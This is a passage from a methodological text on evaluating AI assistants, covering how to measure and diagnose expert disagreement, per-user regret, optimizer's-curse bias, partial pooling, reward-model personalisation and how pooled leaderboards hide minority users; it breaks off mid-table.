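Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, added that majority labels can be inconsistent even when each person's labels are consistent. In their example, the majority labels one sentence as hate speech but not another with similar content. The same can happen with a rubric. In this example, three statisticians judge one answer against three criteria, and each accepts it only if it meets all three.

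| | Right goal | Follows policy | Can be explained | Accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Statistician B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Statistician C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three statisticians reject the answer, but it passes every criterion by two votes to one, so an evaluator who kept only the majority label for each criterion would record a perfect score.

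*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of later research, argues that majority votes silence minorities, particularly in judgements of toxicity and safety. The argument is weaker for questions of fact, such as whether a program counts siblings twice. Keeping every expert's verdict still makes sense, since an evaluator can calculate a majority later but can't recover the individual verdicts from it.

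### Measuring how much experts disagree

For verdicts of pass or fail, the simplest measure is the share of pairs of experts who disagree. With n experts,

pairwise disagreement = 2 × passes × fails / (n(n − 1))

If three experts pass an answer and two fail it, six of the ten possible pairs of experts disagree, which gives 2 × 3 × 2 / (5 × 4) = 0.6. A four-to-one split gives 0.4. With only two experts, the result is always 0 or 1, so it means little until the evaluator averages it over many answers.

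Average pairwise disagreement is a safer measure than the share of answers with any split, because a larger panel is more likely to contain a dissenter. If each expert independently has a 10% chance of failing an answer, two experts will split on 18% of answers and five will split on 41%. The average pairwise disagreement is 18% in both cases.

Some of the agreement between experts may be due to chance, especially when nearly every answer passes. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

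α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. α can be low even when raw agreement is high, as two tasks in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) show. In each task, three doctoral students in political science decided whether 100 texts were about a given subject. The chance figures below follow from the other two columns.

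| Subject | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal policy | 88% | 55% | 0.73 |
| Commercial issues | 90% | 84% | 0.37 |

Only about 9% of the labels in the commercial task can have been "yes". Two people who each said "yes" to a random 9% of the texts would agree about 84% of the time (0.91² + 0.09²), mostly by both saying "no". The students' agreement was 6 points higher than that, out of a possible 16.

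When few answers miss the user's aim, raw agreement will often be high and α low. The low α is a useful warning that the experts agree that most answers are fine but not about which ones are bad. With few failures, α is also unstable, since a single changed verdict can alter it a lot. Any report should give the pass rate, raw agreement and α together.

A single overall agreement figure can also hide where raters disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a code change. Six people had rated each message from 0 to 4. On 45–50% of the messages, depending on the criterion, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. Agreement on those messages was poor (α of 0.24 to 0.40), compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on messages where the highest and lowest ratings were one point apart.

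The same researchers warn against selecting the items the original raters disagreed on and then comparing those raters with someone else on the same items. The original raters look bad because the items were chosen for their disagreement, so a new rater, whether a person or an automated judge, can look better without having better judgement. To avoid this, one group of experts should pick the contested answers and another should provide the agreement figure.

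### Separating the causes

An evaluator can tell most of the causes apart by going back to the experts three times.

To begin with, each expert judges some of the same answers again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier verdicts. This shows how much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency within each person. Let b be the share of answers on which two experts disagree, and r the share on which one expert's second verdict differs from the first. If these changes are random and equally likely on every answer, then

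share of answers with a stable difference = (b − r) / (1 − 2r)

If two experts disagree on 30% of answers and each changes their own verdict on 12%, they have a stable difference on about 24% of answers, calculated as (0.30 − 0.12) / (1 − 2 × 0.12). If the two rates are equal, there is no evidence of a stable difference.

Repeat ratings matter because experts can be quite inconsistent. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same. Another 37.5% rose by one point, and 25% fell by one point. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, and these percentages could come from as few as eight, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

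Next, the evaluator reveals the missing context, usually the requester's recorded aim, and the experts judge the answers again. If they agree more this time, this suggests that the request or criterion was unclear. The rise in agreement may be modest, as it was for the human judges in the study by Malaviya and colleagues. Closer reading may also explain some of that rise, because the judges who saw the context had to check each answer against it.

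Some experts should judge the answers again without the new context, because disagreements often disappear when experts simply repeat their judgments. Suppose two experts share a standard and each gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of answers. They will disagree on 18% of the answers. If they judge only those answers again, they will disagree on about 18% of them, so about 82% of the disagreements will disappear even without new context.

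Finally, the evaluator asks each expert privately for their reasons before any discussion, since experts who hear each other's reasons may change their minds. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a strict way to identify slips. People explained each label they gave, then judged whether their own explanations supported it. A label counted as an error only if nobody who had chosen it still thought their explanation supported it.

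People's reasons for their answers can also show that they didn't actually disagree. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of labelled online comments, annotators reviewed their differences. They had originally chosen exactly the same answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that were different but equally correct, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining differences came from interpretations that the other annotators accepted as valid.

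The results of the three steps tend to form a pattern.

| Cause | Judging again later | With the missing context | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | The mistaken expert usually changes their verdict | No further effect | The expert withdraws the objection |
| An unclear request or criterion | The split may remain | The split closes | The experts describe different tasks |
| A hard case | Verdicts may change in either direction | The split remains | The experts share a standard but are unsure whether the answer meets it |
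| Different aims | The split remains | The split remains | The experts would make different trade-offs |

An expert's stated reasons aren't conclusive, though. Lin and colleagues trained a language model to imitate each of their nine experts. Adding the expert's stated criteria to a description of their background made the imitation less accurate for seven of them and more accurate for only one. The model was small and dated from 2024, and the experts had described their criteria after scoring, so this doesn't prove the criteria were wrong. A better way to test a stated reason is to change the answer to address it. A statistician who says they rejected the work because they couldn't explain it to a lawyer should accept a version with a simpler statistical model.

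How to interpret disagreement also depends on the wording of the question. Experts who answer "Does this serve the recorded aim?" are meant to apply the requester's priorities, so their own should make no difference. To learn how the experts' own aims differ, evaluators need to ask "Would you use this?" instead.

### The HealthBench analysis

The most detailed evidence on the causes of disagreement comes from medicine. HealthBench is an OpenAI test in which a language model grades AI responses to health questions against a list of criteria. To check the model's grading, OpenAI also had physicians judge whether responses met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, February 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. They covered 29,511 cases, each combining a question, a response and one of 34 criteria. The physicians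 disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas first asked what explained the verdicts themselves. They coded each verdict as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and divided up the variance:

- 2.4% was due to the physician, because some are more lenient than others;
- 15.8% was due to the criterion, because some are harder to meet;
- 81.8% was left over.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between responses that both physicians recognised, because the statistical model had no term for the individual case. The published figures allow a rough estimate of each part. Two physicians judged nearly every case, and the average variance within a pair is half the rate at which pairs split, or about 0.11. That is about 62% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves about 60% as disagreement. The other 22 points of the 81.8% are differences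 between cases on which the physicians agreed.

The small share due to physicians is evidence against large, stable differences in how strictly they apply such criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the rate of disagreement changed by only 0.06 percentage points. A physician could still be strict about one criterion and lenient about another, which would not show up in an average. Allowing for this possibility halved the share due to the criterion and left the 81.8% unchanged. If the lost half reflects physicians' different readings of the criteria, stable differences between physicians still account for only about 10% of the total variance.

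It isn't clear what explains the rest of the disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so we can't tell whether a verdict reflects a physician's consistent reaction to that case or one they might have reversed the next day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. The physicians may be more consistent than that, but nobody has tested whether they are.

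For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether the question involved uncertainty and of what kind.

| Type of uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| True medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, and in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high in the first group (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). True medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, with an odds ratio of 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25). Perhaps physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled can still agree that a good response should say so.

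Missing context increases disagreement but explains only about 3% of its variance. Physicians split on 28% of the cases with missing or ambiguous information and on 13% of the cases with complete, clear information. If better questions reduced the first rate to 13%, the overall rate across both groups would fall from about 19% to 13%. That would be worth doing, but most of the splits would remain.

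Even that estimate may be optimistic, because missing context was not randomly assigned to questions. Criteria about whether the response should ask for more context had the highest disagreement rate of any group of criteria, at 30.0%. If physicians applied these criteria mostly to questions with missing context, some of the extra disagreement on those questions may come from the criteria rather than the missing context.

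### When experts do apply different standards

A smaller study of psychiatrists found the large, stable differences between raters that HealthBench lacks. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 AI responses on eight qualities, using five-point scales. Despite the training, real differences between responses accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variance in ratings, depending on the quality.

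The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a response made its limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. The α was −0.20, worse than chance, because the two were applying consistent but different standards. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted the assistant to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

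Part of this disagreement seems to come from an unclear criterion. If an evaluator replaced it with two narrower ones, "says that it is an AI" and "suggests professional help", the psychiatrists would probably agree on whether each response met them. They would still disagree about whether the reminder was necessary, because they want different things from an assistant.

HealthBench's physicians may have differed less partly because its criteria were narrower. Physicians had also agreed on those criteria in advance, which would have removed many that they saw differently. A low physician share on agreed criteria therefore doesn't mean that physicians would have written the same criteria. Jafari and colleagues chose three psychiatrists for their varied backgrounds, so their results can show that such differences exist but not how common they are.

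### Using models to find the hard cases

Going back to experts repeatedly is expensive, so it helps to know which answers are likely to divide them, and disagreement between language models gives some indication. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models the texts that their three students had labelled in 14 tasks. Two models picked at random would disagree about 8% of the time on texts where the students were unanimous, and about 24% of the time on texts where the students disagreed.

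Five subject specialists then labeled 20 texts from one of two of these tasks. Half of the texts had produced the least disagreement between models, and half the most. Agreement between specialists fell from 93% on the first half to 60% on the second. The sample is small, but the large drop suggests that expertise alone doesn't resolve the difficult cases.

Some of the difficulty came from the instructions. On one task, clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised the students' agreement (α) from about 0.27 to 0.64. The students wrote both the paper and the new rules, which may have helped them agree. But crowd workers, who had no part in writing the rules, also did better with them.

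Higher agreement doesn't guarantee a better criterion, however. Aroyo and Welty describe guidelines that told people to treat geographic relations as permanent. People following that rule can agree perfectly that a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving the capital to escape the chaos there places her in the capital, even though that answer is wrong. Whenever an evaluator clarifies a criterion, the expert who set the task should confirm that it still matches the recorded aim.

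He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement between models to decide where to spend experts' time. Two education specialists had spent six months developing a codebook, a set of rules for labelling what tutors do in lessons. The researchers had six models apply an early version of the codebook to 6,595 tutor remarks. Each specialist then labelled 60 remarks on which the models disagreed and explained every choice, which took just under three hours. A language model used those explanations to rewrite the codebook.

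| Codebook | Models' agreement with the specialists' labels |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| After six months of revision by the specialists | 57.8% |
| Rewritten from labels and reasons for contested remarks | 64.9% |

Asking the specialists to edit a model's proposed revisions hardly helped, with results of 52.0% and 53.7%. This suggests that experts contribute more by judging difficult cases than by correcting general rules, which fits Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell.

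The specialists labelled the contested remarks after finishing the six months of work and could draw on everything they had learned, so the comparison doesn't show that three hours can replace six months. The study also covers only two people and one project. It didn't test having the specialists explain their choices on randomly chosen remarks, so some of the improvement may not come from selecting remarks by disagreement.

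Models can also agree with one another and be wrong. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compared automated judges with experts on reviews of scientific literature, two models agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality, including those on which they matched the experts poorly. On the child-welfare request, all six models that Zhang and Coston tested in August missed the right quantity, so a search for disagreement about it would have found nothing to send to an expert.

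Experts should therefore also judge a random sample of the answers on which models agree, and the evaluator should weight each group by its share of all answers. Suppose models disagree about 20% of answers, and experts reject 40% of those and 5% of the rest. The overall rejection rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%, or 12%. An evaluator who sampled equally from both groups and did not weight them would report 22.5%.

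## Calculating regret for each user

Suppose experts reject 12% of an assistant's answers. The rejections might be spread over everyone who uses the assistant, or they might all come from the same few people. The percentage also doesn't reveal whether those people could have got something better elsewhere. An evaluator can find out by calculating *per-user regret*, which for user u and assistant a is

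regret(u, a) = max V(u, o) − V(u, a)

Here V(u, o) is the value of option o to that user, and the maximum covers every option the user could have had, including a itself. Regret is zero when a is the user's best option, and it can't be negative.

A user can have low regret and still be served badly. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), which uses the same formula for suggesting activities to travellers, distinguishes regret from harm for this reason. If every option leaves someone worse off, choosing the least bad one still gives zero regret. Similarly, if an evaluator compares only assistants and they all misread an expert equally badly, the expert's regret is zero.

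### Three baselines

The result therefore depends on what the evaluator compares the assistant with. Suppose the child-welfare statistician values assistant A's answer at 3 out of 10.

| Baseline | Value to the statistician | Loss from using A | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best other assistant | 9 | 6 | Should this person switch? |
| A, told the recorded aim | 8 | 5 | How much does A lose by not knowing what this person wanted? |
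| The statistician's own unaided work | 7 | 4 | Would this person have done better not to ask? |

An agency choosing which assistant to buy needs the comparison with other assistants. Adding another assistant to the list can raise the regret but never lower it, so a report should name the options, and each should be one the user could have chosen in advance. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) shows how much this matters. If ten models each have a 10% chance of answering correctly, someone who has to pick one in advance succeeds 10% of the time. Someone who can check all ten answers, which few experts have time to do, finds a correct one 65% of the time if the models succeed independently.

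A developer will learn more by telling A the recorded aim, which is the full-information comparison applied to one person. If the other assistants also scored 3 but A scored 8 once it knew the aim, the statistician would gain nothing by switching assistants but a great deal if A asked better questions. The score of 8 should account for the time the statistician spent writing down the aim.

The comparison with unaided work takes the most expert time, because the expert has to do the task alone. It is also the only comparison that can show whether the assistant is worth using. The evaluator should subtract the cost of the expert's time from both values and keep negative losses, because they mean the assistant helped. The evaluator should also flip a coin to decide which tasks the expert does alone, whereas in Anthropic's trial the analysts chose for themselves.

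### Mean regret and largest regret

An organisation that picks one assistant for everyone must also decide how to combine the individual losses. In this example, nine users and one expert choose between two assistants.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Regret with A | Regret with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine users | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| The expert | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Mean | 7.5 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
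| Largest | | | 6 | 2 |

A has the higher mean value and the lower mean regret. These two measures always rank assistants in the same order, because mean regret is the mean value of each user's best option (8.1 here) minus the assistant's mean value. Mean regret also shows how much improvement is possible. If the organisation paid for both assistants and let people choose, the average user would gain 0.6 points over A.

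An organisation that chooses by the mean treats a point as equally important whoever gets it, so many small gains can outweigh one large loss. With A, the nine ordinary users gain 18 points between them and the expert loses 6. The choice also depends on who is in the sample. A has the higher mean when there are more than three ordinary users for each expert, so an evaluator who recruited three ordinary users and two experts would recommend B.

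Choosing by the largest regret ignores how many people are on each side. B would still win with 999 ordinary users, who would lose 1,998 points in total to spare one expert a loss of 6. One careless rating could also decide the result. This rule is a version of *minimax regret*, which picks the outcome with the smallest worst-case loss (*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, 2026). That paper considers the worst case over the preferences a decision-maker might hold, whereas this rule considers it over people.

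The mean is reasonable when losses are small and easy to reverse, such as a few minutes of extra reading. The largest regret deserves more weight when the expert could end up with a risk model that screens out children in danger. A compromise is to choose the assistant with the highest mean among those that keep every user's regret below a preset limit. With a limit of 3 points, that would be assistant B.

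### Putting a number on value

The example takes the values for granted, but an evaluator has to measure them somehow.

| Measure | What the user does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores each answer from 0 to 10 | People use the scale differently |
| Pairwise preference | Picks the better of two answers | A choice doesn't show how much better |
| Correction time | Repairs the answer until it is usable | A fault that the user misses takes no time |
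| Willingness to use | Says whether they would use the result as it is | A yes or no carries little information, so it takes many tasks |

An evaluator can use the Bradley–Terry model to turn one person's pairwise preferences into scores, but the scores measure how consistently the person chooses, not how much is at stake. If one statistician always picks assistant B over assistant A because B's notes are tidier, and another picks B 80% of the time because A sometimes puts children at risk, the first will seem to lose more from using A.

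To calculate regret from choices, the evaluator also has to decide how one person's scores relate to another's. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) uses simulated students who choose between six styles of tutoring. It gives each student's favourite answer a value of 1 and divides the gaps below it by the same constant for everyone. This makes it possible to calculate regret, but it assumes that all the students like their favourite answers equally.

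Ratings show the size of a difference, but one person's 7 may be another's 5. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) asked roughly 3,350 online workers calibration questions that should have had the same answer for everyone. People used the scales in substantially different ways, and the differences were related to their demographics.

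Regret removes part of this problem because it compares two ratings by the same person. Adding two points to every rating doesn't change a person's regret, but someone who uses the whole scale will seem to lose more than someone who stays between 5 and 8. To check for this, an evaluator can ask everyone to rate the same few descriptions, such as "The code runs, but you need half an hour to adapt it." But half an hour may matter more to a surgeon than to a student, so a different rating doesn't always mean a different use of the scale.

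It is easier to test how differently people would have to use the scale to change the decision. Suppose one of the expert's points is worth k points from an ordinary user. A's mean regret becomes 0.6k, against 1.8 for B, so A has the lower mean unless k is more than 3. A's largest regret becomes 6k, against 2 for B, so B has the lower maximum unless k is less than a third. Both results would hold even if people used the scale fairly differently.

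The steps on a scale may also be unequal, so that going from 3 to 4 means more than going from 7 to 8. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) recalculated over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 economics papers on wellbeing to allow for this. The directions of effects were very robust, but comparisons of their sizes were unreliable. If ratings of assistants behave similarly, "experts do better with B" is a safer conclusion than "experts lose three times as much as other users."

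Measuring correction time in minutes avoids this problem. The people who have to act on the result also understand minutes, so corrections are worth timing on at least some tasks, even if ratings are the main measure.

### Rankings for 115 individual users

Calculating regret for each user is worthwhile only if people's rankings of assistants differ substantially. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) argues that they do. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. For each of the 115 users with at least 25 votes, the researchers ranked 20 models and correlated that ranking with the overall one. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

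Gârbacea and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.04 using the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 using Elo, a chess rating system that adjusts both models' scores after each comparison. They conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" as a guide to choosing a model.

The votes can't support that conclusion without further checks. They come from a dataset of 33,000 conversations that LMSYS (2023), the group behind the website, collected between April and June 2023, so they provide little evidence about today's models. There are also few votes per user. The users asked 59 questions each on average. With two models per vote, each model appears about six times per user, and the votes can cover at most 59 of the 190 possible pairs. A model that a user would prefer 60% of the time has a 46% chance of winning three or fewer of its six comparisons.

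A rough calculation shows what this does to the correlations. Suppose all 115 users had identical tastes, and the models' true Bradley–Terry scores had a standard deviation of 0.5. A model one standard deviation above the average would then beat an average model 62% of the time. Six comparisons measure a model's score with an error variance of about 1 / (6 × 0.25), or 0.67, so a typical user's scores would correlate with the true ones at about

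0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.67) = 0.52

With a standard deviation of 0.3, the figure would be 0.34. The Elo result of 0.43 lies between the two figures, so people with identical preferences could have produced it.

The correlation of 0.04 is harder to explain. Noise of this kind could push it so low only if the models were almost equally good, and then Elo should also have produced a correlation near zero. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences. It seems more likely that the method fails with so few votes. A model that won all its comparisons has no finite Bradley–Terry score, and models that a user never compared, even indirectly, have no common scale, so the software may return almost arbitrary numbers. Elo starts every model at the same score and, with the setting used here, moves it by at most 32 points per vote, which limits such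 errors.

There is some evidence that the personal rankings aren't pure noise. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted users' Elo scores from the topics and style of their questions, and their error was 35% lower than if they had assumed everyone was average. But they tested this on only 18 users and chose the model's design by how well it predicted scores for those same 18.

### Separating taste from noise

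A *split-half* check measures how reliable the personal rankings are. The evaluator divides each user's votes at random into two halves, ranks the models from each half, and correlates the two rankings. The average correlation r is too low for the full set of votes, because each half contains only half the data. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which applies the method to models' test results, gives the usual correction:

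reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

The square root of the reliability is the highest correlation we could expect between a personal ranking and a perfectly measured overall one. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses the same ceiling and notes that both formulas are only approximate for rankings.

Suppose the halves correlate at 0.15. The reliability is then 0.26 and the ceiling is 0.51, so an observed correlation of 0.43 would mean a true correlation of about 0.84 (0.43 / 0.51), and users would agree quite closely with the overall ranking. If the halves correlated at 0.60, the ceiling would be 0.87 and the same observed correlation would mean a true one of about 0.50, which would be good evidence that users' tastes differ.

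The evaluator has to run this check on each user separately, because pooled votes can be extremely reliable even when each person's votes are mostly noise. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI answers, reports split-half reliabilities of 0.95 to 0.999, but these are for the combined preferences of all its participants.

Another check is to simulate users who all have the same preferences. The evaluator keeps each real user's list of comparisons, draws every winner at random using the overall scores, and runs the same ranking software on the simulated votes. If the simulated users also average about 0.43 with Elo, the result is not evidence that real users' tastes differ. If they average 0.04 with Bradley–Terry, the problem is in the method. The evaluator can conclude that real users' preferences differ only if real users score well below the simulated ones.

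A larger study, *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026), avoids ranking models from a few dozen votes. It used 115,396 votes from the same website, from 2024 and 2025, to estimate how widely tastes vary across the whole population. For example, the average user slightly prefers answers with tables, but an estimated 42% prefer answers without them. The researchers then simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from these estimates and ten models to choose from.

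Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model on average, but a different model was best for 53% of the simulated users. Giving each user their own best model would win only 55% of comparisons against giving everyone Gemini, where 50% would mean no improvement. Most users can therefore have a different favourite and still lose little by using the model that is best on average. This is a good reason to report the size of regret as well as how many users have any.

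When Gemini was told about a user's tastes, its answers won 68% of comparisons against ordinary Gemini answers. The best of ten models' answers, chosen for each user after all ten had been seen, won 65%. Picking the best of ten answers from Gemini alone achieved about two-thirds of the gain from choosing among models, so much of that gain came from having more answers to choose from rather than from differences between models.

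These are predictions from a statistical model of votes, and the tastes are mostly about style. Links accounted for 42% of the gain from telling Gemini what users liked, and the model counts a link whether or not it works. Fradkin and colleagues also couldn't tell lasting tastes from changes of mood, because the website can connect few votes to the same person, and most of those come from one sitting. So the study is decent evidence that preferences vary, but it doesn't measure what experts lose when an assistant misreads their aims.

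### Why the best of several noisy scores exaggerates regret

Noise also affects regret in a second way, because the formula compares an assistant with whichever option scored highest. That option is probably good, but luck probably raised its score too. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, which the online article *Optimizer's curse* repeats, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

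With ten equally good options, the expected regret is 1.54 standard errors. Suppose an expert rates ten such assistants on four tasks each, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points across tasks. Each average then has a standard error of 1 point, so the expected regret for each assistant is about 1.5 points, even though the expert loses nothing by using it. For a user who rated each assistant on 100 tasks, it would be only about 0.3 points. Experts often supply less data than other users because there are fewer of them and their time is expensive, so this bias alone could make them look badly served.

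This bias is large enough to matter in practice. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times on each question and found that picking the model with the best average for each question inflated accuracy estimates by up to 8.7%. The bias generally falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes about four times as many runs.

The simplest remedy is to choose the best option using some of the tasks and measure its value on the others. Here are one expert's average ratings for three assistants.

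| | Tasks 1–4 | Tasks 5–8 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 7.0 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |

Using all eight tasks, B looks best and the regret with A is 1.5. If we pick the best option using only tasks 1–4, we still pick B, but it is no better than A on tasks 5–8. If we pick using only tasks 5–8, we pick C, which beats A by 1 point on tasks 1–4. The average of these two held-out results is 0.5. This held-out estimate tends to be too low, because we will sometimes pick the wrong option when we use only half the data. On average, the true regret lies between the held-out estimate and the estimate from all eight tasks.

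*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) estimated how much two models would gain if someone could choose the best number of attempts for each science problem. The apparent gains were 14 and 17 points, and a similar check using held-out data lowered them by 2.2 and 2.6 points.

Chance affects the largest regret even more than the mean, because the evaluator picks the best option for each user and then picks the user with the largest regret. With several hundred users and a few ratings from each, that user may rank first mainly by chance. The evaluator should collect new ratings from that user before relying on the figure.

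### Partial pooling

Holding out data is wasteful when an expert has rated only a few tasks. *Partial pooling* uses all the ratings but pulls each person's result towards the average of a group, and pulls harder when the person has supplied less data. Let d be the amount by which a person prefers B to A. The estimate is

estimate = w × (own d) + (1 − w) × (group's average d)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

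where n is the number of tasks the person rated, σ is how much d varies from one task to the next, and τ is how much people's true values of d differ.

In the earlier example, the expert preferred B by 6 points, and the average over all ten users was −1.2, a mild preference for A. If σ is 4, τ is 2 and the expert rated four tasks, w is 0.5 and the estimate is 2.4 points. With 16 tasks, w rises to 0.8 and the estimate to about 4.6. The expert still does better with B, but the loss from using A is probably less than 6 points.

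Partial pooling is well established. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, Smith and Winkler's paper and one the statistician co-wrote a year later both used its general form, hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) applies the method to clinicians' judgements of answers to mental healthcare questions, to smooth estimates based on little data while preserving differences between clinicians.

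But pooling can hide the people an evaluator is looking for. If experts want something different from other users, pulling their estimates towards the average of a group made up mostly of those users will understate their loss. Suppose the other experts in the field prefer B by 4 points on average. Pooling with them instead gives this expert an estimate of 5 points, about twice the earlier one. The evaluator should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results, and report the unpooled figures as well.

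Pooling also helps an assistant learn about a new user. In simulations by Fradkin and colleagues, the system began with the average tastes and updated them after each choice. It had closed 29% of the gap between having only the average tastes and having complete knowledge of the user's after 10 choices, and 58% after 40. The simulated users came from the same distribution the system started with, so learning the tastes of a real expert with very unusual ones might take much longer.

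### Can reward models predict individual preferences?

Collecting enough expert ratings for these calculations is slow, so it would help if a *reward model* could supply the ratings. A reward model is an AI model that scores answers, usually so that developers can train other models to produce answers people like.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models can recognise what a particular person wants. It used 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each from a different person and paired with a list of what that person wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human raters gave the two answers similar scores for general quality, but for meeting the personal criteria they gave the first about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

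The best reward model had no information about the person, yet it picked the right answer 75.9% of the time in its strongest subject area, where guessing would give 50%. It could have beaten guessing without predicting individual tastes, because some personal criteria are things that most people want. The answers that avoided the listed criteria were also slightly worse in general, with helpfulness scores of 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the other answers.

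When Gemini-3-Flash was given the person's list, it was right 97.8–99.1% of the time. But the same model had written the answers to follow or avoid that list, and the people who asked the questions never judged those answers, so the test was easier than predicting a real user's judgment.

The most useful test is whether a model can work out the criteria from a person's earlier questions. Adding those questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first turned the questions into a list of likely criteria. Reward models the researchers trained for personalisation still stayed below 72% accuracy in every subject area, with or without the earlier questions.

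Reward models can therefore apply written preferences but are poor at inferring unwritten ones. An evaluator using one to estimate regret should give it the expert's recorded aim and check its scores against some of the expert's own scores. A reward model with no information about the user gives an answer the same score no matter who asked for it. In the example of the ten users, it would choose the same assistant for all of them, and the estimate would miss the expert's 6 points of regret.

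## Reporting results without hiding small groups of users

Even an evaluator who has measured every user's regret usually has to report the results in a few figures, and a single pooled figure can hide the experts almost completely. Suppose people compare assistants A and B. Ordinary users cast 95% of the votes and prefer A 60% of the time. Experts cast the other 5% and prefer A only 20% of the time. The pooled figure is

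0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 20% = 58%

The overall result would have been 60% if the experts had voted like everyone else. Their strong preference for B lowers it by two points, and B would win only if experts cast more than a quarter of the votes.

The figure for experts alone needs many more votes to be useful. The ranges below are 95% intervals, calculated assuming that each vote comes from a different person.

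| Total votes | Pooled preference for A | Votes from experts | Experts' preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 58% (51–65%) | 10 | 20% (6–51%) |
| 2,000 | 58% (56–60%) | 100 | 20% (13–29%) |

With 200 votes, the evaluator can't rule out that experts like the two assistants equally. With 2,000, the evaluator can see that experts prefer B, but only by counting their votes separately. In a pooled ranking, the extra votes only make the evaluator more confident that A is better. Even unlimited votes from the same mix of people would leave the pooled result at 58%.

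Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, the voting website from the previous section (later renamed LMArena, and now Arena). LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 and Grok 4.1 scored 1465 on all prompts. On prompts that seemed to come from experts, Opus scored 1545 and Grok scored 1440. On the site's scale, a model that leads another by g points would win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)) of their comparisons, so Grok would win 51% against Opus on all prompts, but Opus would win 65% on expert prompts. Someone who read only the general ranking would have thought the two models were about equally good.

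### Two populations that vote alike

Pooled votes can also hide a group much larger than 5%. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six assistants, a to f, and two populations of users.

| Population | Share of users | Order of preference, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | abcdef |
| 1 | 40% | fedcba |
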